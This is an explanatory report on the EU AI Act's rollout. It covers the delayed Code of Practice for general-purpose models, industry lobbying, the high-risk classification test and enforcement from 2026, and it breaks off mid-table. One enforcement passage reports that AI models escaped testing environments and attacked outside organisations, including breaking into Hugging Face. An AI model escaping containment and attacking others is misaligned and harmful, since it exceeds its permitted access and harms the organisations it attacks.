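# The EU AI Act from April to June 2025: the late Code of Practice and the calls for a pause

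## The AI Act and its timetable in spring 2025

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, pass EU laws. They reached an informal agreement on the Act in December 2023. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

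The AI Act's duties start in stages, and most had not yet taken effect on 1 April 2025. The first stage already applied, and the EU had four months to prepare the second, which concerns the models behind products such as ChatGPT. A code of practice for the companies that make those models missed its legal deadline of 2 May, and over the following weeks companies, trade associations and some governments asked the EU to pause the law.

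### What the Act regulates

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. The definition covers both software that learns from data and software that reasons from rules and facts encoded by human experts. A model is only a component. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, it becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

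The rules for AI systems depend on the risk. Some practices are illegal, including certain kinds of social scoring and the use of AI to detect employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a toy or a machine, or if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight sensitive areas, including law enforcement and border control. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must have a risk management process, control the quality of its data, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions for deployers, the organisations that will use the system.

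Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter transparency duties. People must be told when they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated images or recordings that look real must be labelled. All other systems are free of obligations. When the Commission proposed the Act, an estimated 85% of AI systems were expected to fall into this unregulated group, which is relevant to the criticism that the Act burdens AI in general.

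Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to *AI Act implementation timeline*, a note from Parliament's research service (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025). A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation up to date and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, because the Act treats those models as a source of "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They must notify the Commission when they are developing such a model, and assess and reduce its risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

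### Entry into force, application and enforcement

The Act has three kinds of date, and much of the later argument about a pause depended on the differences between them. Entry into force is when the text becomes part of EU law, which for the whole Act was 1 August 2024. Application is when a given duty starts to bind those it addresses. Enforcement begins when an authority can investigate and fine, which may be later still.

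The bans went through all of these steps. They have applied since 2 February 2025, so a company that ran emotion recognition on its office staff in March 2025 was breaking the law. But the chapter on penalties did not apply until 2 August 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* therefore says the bans became enforceable that month. A year after they began to apply, the forum knew of no authority that had announced action under them. The Commission's own timeline puts the start of enforcement at 2 August 2026, when the Act generally begins to apply, including its chapter on market surveillance.

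Writers on the Act often confuse these terms. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the bans as "entering into force" in February 2025, but that is when they began to apply. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's in-house research body, dates the Act's adoption to August 2024, but the Council had voted to adopt it more than two months earlier.

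The table gives the timetable as of 1 April 2025. Most of the dates also appear in the original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The two deadlines for guidance come from Articles 56 and 6 of the Act.

| Date | What was due | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans apply; staff who work with AI must have adequate knowledge of it ("AI literacy") | Providers and deployers |
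| 2 May 2025 | Code of Practice for general-purpose models ready | AI Office |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply; member states name their authorities and set penalties | Model providers, member states |
| 2 February 2026 | Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III and transparency duties apply; fines for providers of general-purpose models become possible | Providers and deployers; Commission |
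| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply; general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply | Providers and deployers |

Providers of general-purpose models had to meet their obligations from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. In an answer on its enforcement powers over these providers, the Commission says that they must already comply during that year. Providers had two extra years to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

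Older high-risk systems also had an exemption. The Act would generally apply to systems on the market before 2 August 2026 only after a significant modification, though systems for public authorities had a later deadline. Postponing the 2026 date would give companies more time to prepare, but unless lawmakers kept the old cut-off, it would also increase the number of systems that escape the requirements.

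### Standards, codes and guidelines

The Act's requirements are broad by design. The accuracy of a high-risk system must be "appropriate", and its provider must reduce the remaining risks until they are "judged to be acceptable". *Implementing the AI Act*, written by Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform in late 2024, counts this as a strength because the same wording can require more of companies as the technology improves. But an engineer cannot tell from the law what to test or which result is good enough. The European Ombudsman notes that EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislation setting the essential requirements and technical standards supplying the detail.

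A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standardisation body writes at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations, in May 2023 to deliver standards by 30 April 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society and join through their national bodies, while Commission officials attend as observers. Once a standard is finished, the Commission compares it with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

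That reference gives the standard its legal force, known as the presumption of conformity. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use one must work out for itself what the Act requires and defend its reading to a regulator. Marcelin and Killmayer report that the Joint Research Centre considered it crucial for the standards to come out before the high-risk duties began in August 2026. By spring 2025, work on the standards was clearly running late.

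The standards being drafted covered only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, where duties began a year earlier, lawmakers provided a quicker, temporary tool, the Code of Practice. The AI Office, part of the Commission, organised the drafting. Independent experts wrote the text, and close to a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups took part. The Code is voluntary. A provider that follows it can cite this as evidence of compliance, but only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity.

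The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the law. They don't bind companies or courts, but a company would be unwise to ignore them, since the Commission may later investigate it. The Commission published the first set, on the banned practices, on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, which shows how tight the schedule already was. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that these guidelines are non-binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

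The Act also sets out what happens if the documents come late. Under Article 41, the Commission may write "common specifications" if the standardisation bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no usable standard is expected soon. The European Commission's *Article 41* makes these stronger than a standard, since a company that departs from them must justify its choice and show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Similarly, Article 56 allowed the Commission to issue common rules for providers of general-purpose models if the Code was not final by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. In both cases the rules take the form of an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member-state representatives votes.

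Neither article changes an application date. If a standard or a code was late and the Commission did not step in, the duties would still begin on the date set in the law, and companies would have to meet them with less guidance than lawmakers had promised. The case for a pause grew out of this mismatch between the fixed dates and the late guidance.

### Who can change what

The Commission has the widest range of powers under the Act. It writes the guidelines, checks the standards and supervises general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can also amend a few parts of the Act on its own, including the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which it must review every year, and the threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk. Meyers objected that a company might design a lightly regulated product and later find it under strict rules.

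The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. It advises and coordinates but cannot impose fines. Under the wording that applied in 2025, the Board and the AI Office together assessed whether a code of practice was adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* gives both that wording and the amended one.

National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems. Each country chooses its own authorities, and Meyers warned that a data protection agency in one country and a product safety regulator in another might read the same provision differently. He recommended that governments either centralise enforcement, as Spain planned to do, or find a quick way to settle conflicting decisions.

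None of these bodies can change an application date. The dates are in Article 113 of the Act, and apart from the few parts the Commission can amend itself, only the ordinary legislative procedure can change the text. The Commission proposes an amendment, and Parliament and the Council must then both adopt it in the same wording. The EU used this procedure in 2024 to delay its deforestation law by one year. Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, cited that precedent when the idea of delaying the AI Act came up. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later amended the AI Act in the same way, moving the two high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so current official timelines no longer match the table above.

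### The political setting

The law's first duties took effect when the EU's leaders had begun to doubt their own rules. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that blamed regulation, among other things, for weak growth. "We are killing our companies", it said of the effect. Ursula von der Leyen, newly re-elected as president of the Commission, told each of her commissioners to cut red tape, which the Commission calls simplification. Technology was an obvious target because the EU had passed several overlapping digital laws in the previous five years, and because the size of the American tech sector largely explains the productivity gap between the EU and the United States. The Centre for European Reform called the AI Act the new Commission's first big test, but was more cautious than many politicians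 about blaming regulation. Meyers, writing for the centre, argued that complex regulation was probably not the main reason for Europe's poor record in tech investment, and that American firms were more likely than European ones to name business regulation as an obstacle to investing.

Pressure also came from Washington. Meyers had expected Donald Trump's return to the White House to bring disputes over EU digital rules, and pointed to the Commission's investigation of X, the social network owned by Trump's ally Elon Musk. Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and rules that burden American companies. The chapter on general-purpose models was especially exposed to this dispute because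 most of the largest models come from outside Europe, and a strict reading in Brussels would mainly affect American firms.

### The EU AI Act Newsletter

*The EU AI Act Newsletter*, which Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute sends out every two weeks, is a convenient record of the months that followed. It is mostly a digest of official documents and other people's journalism. For example, according to the summaries in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*, an issue of November 2024 set out Ireland's list of nine authorities for the protection of fundamental rights and relayed a report from the news service MLex about Italy's plans. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, is a non-profit that campaigns for rules against extreme risks from AI and is on the EU's register of lobbyists. According to the Institute's *Risto Uuk*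 profile, Uuk helped to shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose models and systemic risk. The newsletter is a good guide to what happened and when, but Uuk, who selects its news about those provisions, wanted them in the law.

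## The Code of Practice and the missed deadline of 2 May

Article 56 of the AI Act required the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to be ready by 2 May 2025. The drafters had published three drafts by then, but the final Code did not come out until 10 July. The ten-week delay did not change companies' legal duties, but it left them little time to prepare and started a dispute about who had slowed the work down.

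### What the Code is for

The Code shows providers how to comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, summarise the content used to train it, give information to companies that build products on it, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

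These duties bind a company whether or not it signs the Code, which only adds detail. For example, the Act requires a copyright policy but doesn't describe one. The final Code commits signatories to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants automated programs to leave alone. A company may choose another method, but must then convince the AI Office that it is adequate. A harmonised standard would have given companies firmer protection, but the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines explain which models and companies the duties cover.

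In September 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 experts to write the Code. The thousand or so participants commented on the experts' drafts, which came out in November, December and March. Under Article 56, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".

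Missing the deadline had almost no legal effect. The Act sets no penalty for it, and the Commission's option to impose common rules depended on the later date of 2 August. But the delay left companies only 23 days to prepare after the Code was published on 10 July, instead of the three months they would have had from 2 May.

### The third draft

The draft of 11 March 2025 came almost a month late. It contained 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to providers of models with systemic risk.

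Copyright caused the most disagreement. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, reports that a document from the employers' federation BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter. The second draft had required signatories to check third-party datasets for copyright problems. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof. The third draft only required signatories to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about such datasets. It also replaced a ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

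Rightsholders thought this gave them very little. The European Writers' Council wanted providers to list every copyrighted work they had used, because authors who don't know whether a model was trained on their books can't complain or check that the provider respected an opt-out. The academic publishers' association STM joined a broad coalition that warned the draft could undermine existing legal protections. STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that several governments, including Spain's, wanted a comprehensive revision.

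The drafters also changed the list of systemic risks. The second draft had separated risks that every signatory must assess, such as nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight, from optional "additional risks for consideration". The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list to the optional one, so a provider now had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. The companies could argue that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, whereas much weaker software can also discriminate.

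The third dispute was over outside assessment. A Google executive said in February that requiring tests by third parties went too far. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for mandatory review by qualified and independent third parties, according to its 2025 entry on the Code in the German parliament's lobby register. The final Code is a compromise. It requires independent evaluation of models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

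### How the delay became known

The first public sign that the Code would be late came on 22 April, ten days before the deadline, when the Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models. In the announcement, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission said it expected both the guidelines and the Code "ahead of August 2025". The consultation document gave May or June. The Commission did not comment when asked on 28 April whether it would meet the deadline, but the AI Office used the August wording in an email to participants, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Providers had confirmation of the delay on 2 May, the day of the deadline.

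The AI Office attributed the delay to the participants. One of its officials told Euronews that the Commission had "received a number of requests to leave the consultations open longer" (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The news service MLex gave two other reasons: the Commission wanted to align the Code with the guidelines, and to win the support of the major AI companies while the US government was applying pressure (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*).

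These explanations are compatible. Participants had complained about short deadlines throughout, so the requests for more time were probably real. But they had submitted their final comments at the end of March, and when STM wrote about the postponement it knew of no date for another round. The explanation about the guidelines fits the timing better. The consultation on them ran until 22 May, almost three weeks after the Code's deadline, and a company could hardly decide whether to sign before it knew whether the duties applied to it. Among the large companies, Meta had already said in February that it would not sign the Code as it stood. A voluntary code that the biggest providers reject is of little use to the regulator, and the AI Office official stressed how important it was that they sign.

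### The letter from the US Mission

The American pressure came in a letter from the US Mission to the EU, which the Commission confirmed receiving. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, Bloomberg, April 2025) described the letter, citing people who knew its contents. The Mission called the Code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole and offered EU officials the help of its technology experts. It also sent the letter to several European governments.

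Since the letter was not public, accounts of it differ. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, wrote that the Mission wanted the Code withdrawn. Bloomberg and *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported a narrower demand, that the EU should not adopt the Code in its current form. In STM's still milder account, the Mission acknowledged improvements in the draft and asked for more flexibility, less prescription and better protection of trade secrets. Bloomberg and MLex had the story first-hand, so their version is safer to rely on. A leading AI scientist told MLex that the drafters should treat the letter as helpful suggestions.

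The companies had expected such help. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" in February and said that Meta would make sure the US administration understood its experience in Europe. But the AI Office official saw no change in American companies' behavior after Trump took office and described them as "very proactive".

### Who had access to the drafters

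Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation on 30 April, two days before the deadline. They concluded from confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders that large technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the Code.

The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations as participants. It invited the model providers among them to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen of the providers, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations joined large online meetings where they could neither speak freely nor write comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and heard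 there that only minor changes were still possible. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission in January that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the workshops, which were a separate channel. The Commission had a better defence in Article 56, which gives providers a larger role than other participants. Providers are also the only companies that can sign the Code, and they know most about how their models work.

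Access gave the companies an opportunity to influence the text, but it doesn't prove that they succeeded. The lobby papers are stronger evidence. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale discrimination to become an optional risk, and in the next draft it did. The companies' copyright demands had a similar result. Even so, the drafters may have had their own reasons, such as the Act's narrow definition of systemic risk, and the investigation has no record of their deliberations. The investigation provides good evidence that the companies got much of what they asked for between the second and third drafts, but weaker evidence that the workshops were the cause.

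The two groups also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, the French firm Wavestone, had a contract to promote Microsoft's Copilot assistant in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, considered such ties politically problematic but not automatically a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter in June to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

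The complaints about access continued until drafting ended. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage.

### Which models the rules cover

The guidelines had to define what counts as a general-purpose model, who its provider is and when a model is "placed on the market". The Commission proposed to identify general-purpose models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. In April it suggested a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations for models that can generate text or images. The guidelines it adopted in July raised this to 10<sup>23</sup>, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The tenfold increase removed many smaller models from the scope of the rules. It did not affect the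 Act's separate threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for systemic risk.

The Commission also relaxed the test for companies that modify another company's model. Under the April proposal, such a company would have become a provider itself if the modification used more than a third of 10<sup>22</sup> operations. In July the Commission changed the threshold to a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit rose about a hundredfold, so ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) will rarely turn a customer into a provider.

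The release date matters as much as the size. Suppose one company released a general-purpose model on 3 August 2025 and another already had a similar model on sale in July. The dates in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) give the following result.

| Date | Model released on 3 August 2025 | Model on sale since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Article 53 duties apply from the day of release | Provider has two years to bring the model into line |
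| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines | No change |
| 2 August 2027 | No change | Model must comply, and the Commission can enforce the duties |

If the models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the same dates apply to the Article 55 duties on systemic risk. A provider that released a model a few days earlier could therefore have two more years to comply.

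### The final Code and its signatories

A week before the Code came out, it was still unclear when companies would have to follow it. A Commission spokesman said on 3 July that the AI Board was considering the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules*. That date concerned only the Code, and the legal duties would still begin on 2 August.

The Code of 10 July has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a note from the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures, five of them on copyright. Robots.txt remained contentious because it was not designed for reserving copyright and rightsholders find it too limited, but they had not agreed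 on a replacement. Some technology companies complained that the Code still went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the changes. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the Code.

On 1 August, one day before the duties began, the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment that the Code was adequate, so the Commission had no need to impose common rules. Twenty-six companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. In May the AI Office official had said that nobody had yet proposed signing only part of the Code.

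### From preparation to enforcement

While the drafters were finishing the Code, the AI Office began looking for the expertise it would need to check compliance. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, it announced a €9.08 million tender in May 2025. Five of the six lots each covered a kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; harmful manipulation; and risks to society more broadly. The contractors were to model these risks and develop tests for them. The sixth lot was for software to run such tests on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

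On 16 June the Commission also called for 60 scientists to join a panel that would advise the AI Office and alert it to new risks. Members serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI providers (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Applications closed only in September, after the duties had begun. The panel was at work by autumn 2026, but the AI Office remained small for its task, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

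Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

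Two incidents then gave the AI Office its first serious cases. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases.

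Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests to leading providers concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports her remarks and explains that the Act exempts research, which some lawyers argue puts testing before release outside its scope. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Timing may also be a difficulty, because the break-in at Hugging Face took place before the Commission's powers began, although the duties had applied for almost a year.

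By November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their safety practices. A group of civil society organisations and researchers meanwhile urged EU leaders to enforce the Code in full and to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their own models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

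## The AI Continent Action Plan and the consultation on high-risk AI

While the Code of Practice was running late, the Commission was preparing for the rules on high-risk systems. The first of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the Commission tried to make them easier to follow without changing their dates. In April 2025 it promised companies a help desk and asked them which parts of the Act caused problems. In June it opened a consultation on how a company can tell whether its system is high-risk.

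### What the Action Plan contained

The European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) on 9 April. It is a policy paper without legal force, and most of it concerns investment. Its five parts cover computing power, data, the use of AI in industry and public services, skills, and regulation.

The largest sums are for computing power. The EU and its partner countries run a network of public supercomputers, and by March 2025 they had selected 13 "AI Factories", centres where start-ups, researchers and public bodies can use an AI supercomputer and get help with data and training. The Commission expected total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories to reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. Nine new supercomputers and an upgrade to an existing one were to more than triple the network's AI capacity.

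The Commission also wanted up to five "AI Gigafactories" for training the most advanced models. Each would have more than 100,000 advanced processors, compared with at most 25,000 in the best AI Factory machines. The €20 billion for them was part of InvestAI, a €200 billion initiative that von der Leyen had announced in Paris in February. Both sums include private investment that the Commission hoped to attract, so they are much larger than the EU's own contribution. The EU and the member states would give grants for each gigafactory, and private partners would finance the rest, possibly with help from InvestAI to reduce their risk.

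The measures on data, adoption and skills are more modest. The Commission planned "data labs" attached to the AI Factories and a strategy to make more data available to developers. It set aside nearly €700 million for research and development in generative AI, and announced an AI Skills Academy with fellowships for young researchers from outside the EU.

Much of this was already public before April. The main new investment measure was an invitation for companies and governments to express interest in building a gigafactory, with the formal call to follow in the last quarter of 2025. The gigafactories were still being planned in November 2026, so a company that needed 100,000 processors in Europe could not yet rent them from one. Xinhua reported that von der Leyen, at a discussion of AI among EU leaders in Dublin that month, said Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. That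 was more gigafactories than the Action Plan had proposed.

### The Service Desk and "possible simplification"

The plan discusses the AI Act near the end, in about two pages. The Commission wrote that the Act's success would depend mainly on "how workable its rules are in practice". Mainly to help smaller companies, it promised to open an AI Act Service Desk in July 2025, where a team in the AI Office would answer questions free of charge. Companies could also use decision trees and other tools to check which rules apply to them.

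The Service Desk is now operating, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page refers readers to it for any question about the law. The desk can explain a duty to a company that finds the text confusing, but it cannot supply the missing technical standards that many companies were worried about in spring 2025.

The more controversial passages were about simplification. With the plan, the Commission opened a public consultation on the use of AI in industry, which included questions about difficulties with the AI Act. The answers were to inform further help for companies "and possible simplification of the AI Act". They would also feed into a wider review of whether EU digital law, including the AI Act, suited the needs of smaller businesses. The Commission wrote that this review would go "beyond necessary guidance and standards", which implied that the law itself might change. In its questions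 and answers on the plan, the Commission also connected the consultation with an evaluation of "the need to simplify digital legislation".

A few paragraphs later, however, the Commission wrote that the EU should "in principle" first gain experience with the new rules and evaluate their effect before it considers any new legislation on AI. Defenders of the Act could quote this as a promise to leave it alone for some years. But the promise was weak, because it was qualified by "in principle" and concerned new legislation, which need not include amendments to an existing law. Those who had read the plan as an opening to change the Act were proved right seven months later, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

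The plan did not propose any delay. The Commission promised to have the implementing measures ready before the corresponding rules began to apply. The Code of Practice was only just ready in time, and the guidelines on high-risk systems would have been late if lawmakers had not moved the application date.

### The consultation of June 2025

Article 6 of the Act sets out when a system is high-risk. It also required the Commission to publish guidelines on the subject, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. To gather material for them, the Commission held a consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

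ActuIA's *The European Commission Launches a Public Consultation on High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that the questionnaire asked about the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk, and about the obligations and responsibilities of the companies that develop and use such systems. The resulting guidelines deal only with classification. The Commission intends to cover the requirements, and the division of responsibility between suppliers and customers, in further documents.

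### The Article 6 test

Providers apply the test themselves before putting a system on the market. The steps below follow the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

1. **Intended purpose.** The provider establishes what the system is for. This depends on how the provider describes it in the instructions, the advertising and the technical documentation.
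2. **Product route.** The system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that comes under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. That product must also need an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.
3. **Listed-use route.** The system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III.
4. **Exemptions.** A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk rules under Article 6(3) if it does only one of four things. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions for a person to review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.
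5. **Profiling.** None of the exemptions is available if the system profiles people, which means that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about them, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

Under the product route, AI in a product covered by an Annex I law is not high-risk if the manufacturer may assess the product on its own. The exemptions don't apply to this route. Under the listed-use route, a system is high-risk only if its use is listed under one of the eight areas in Annex III. Employment is one of these areas, for example, but the Act lists only certain uses within it, and these don't cover most office software.

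The profiling rule only stops providers of systems with a listed use from relying on an exemption, so the common shorthand "profiling is always high-risk" is too broad. An online shop that recommends shoes based on past purchases is profiling its customers, but selling shoes is not a listed use, so the shop needs no exemption.

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a provider that relies on one of the four conditions must document which one it meets and why the system does no profiling, and must register the system in an EU database. Neither requirement applies to systems outside Annex III.

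### Two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells two products to recruiters. One reads the applications for a vacancy and ranks the applicants by how well they match it. The other converts applicants' CVs into a common layout without changing anything else.

Neither product is a safety component, so only the uses listed in Annex III matter. The ranking software clearly falls under point 4(a), which covers recruitment and selection and names filtering applications and evaluating candidates. None of the exemptions fits, because the ranking is itself an assessment and no person has yet made a decision that the software could improve or check. Profiling would rule out an exemption in any case, and the software uses personal data to predict how well someone would suit the job. The provider therefore has to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. It can't avoid them by leaving the final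 choice to a recruiter, because human oversight is one of them.

The reformatting tool also processes job applications, so it arguably comes under point 4(a) too. But it is not high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task and handles personal data without evaluating anyone, which means it does no profiling. The Act's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose) give a system that turns unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

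Products between these two are harder to classify. If the second tool also extracts each applicant's years of experience, a recruiter can sort the CVs by that number. The developer could argue that this is still only structuring data. But a recruiter with 500 applications may open only the first 20, and the other applicants have no chance. Under Article 6(3), an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision, but the Act gives no measure of how much influence is material. A developer in summer 2025 had to guess, and a wrong guess would mean either needless compliance costs or an illegal product.

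### A late draft

The Commission missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 for its guidelines on high-risk AI. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a spokesperson told the news site Euractiv the draft was "subject to a revised timeline" so that the Commission could take in as much feedback as possible. The consultation had closed more than six months earlier, so the feedback can explain only part of the delay. The IAPP considers the late guidelines an important reason why the Digital Omnibus passed so quickly.

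The draft appeared on 19 May 2026, ten months after the consultation closed. The Commission first gave the public until 23 June to comment, then extended the deadline to 23 July, the date given on its Service Desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the original timetable, the duties for the uses in Annex III would have begun ten days later, so companies would have had to classify their systems using only a draft.

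*EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm William Fry, describes the draft as the rigorous guidance that industry had been asking for, but notes that it came at an awkward time, in the same week as the decision to move the deadlines. The guidance was useful but no longer urgent.

### How the draft treats the doubtful cases

The draft gives dozens of examples, and those on recruitment confirm both results above. Ranking tools are high-risk even when recruiters can override the ranking, because in practice the scores are a main basis for the decision. Converting file formats can count as a preparatory task. The table shows how the European Commission's draft classifies these and other recruitment tools.

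| What the tool does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
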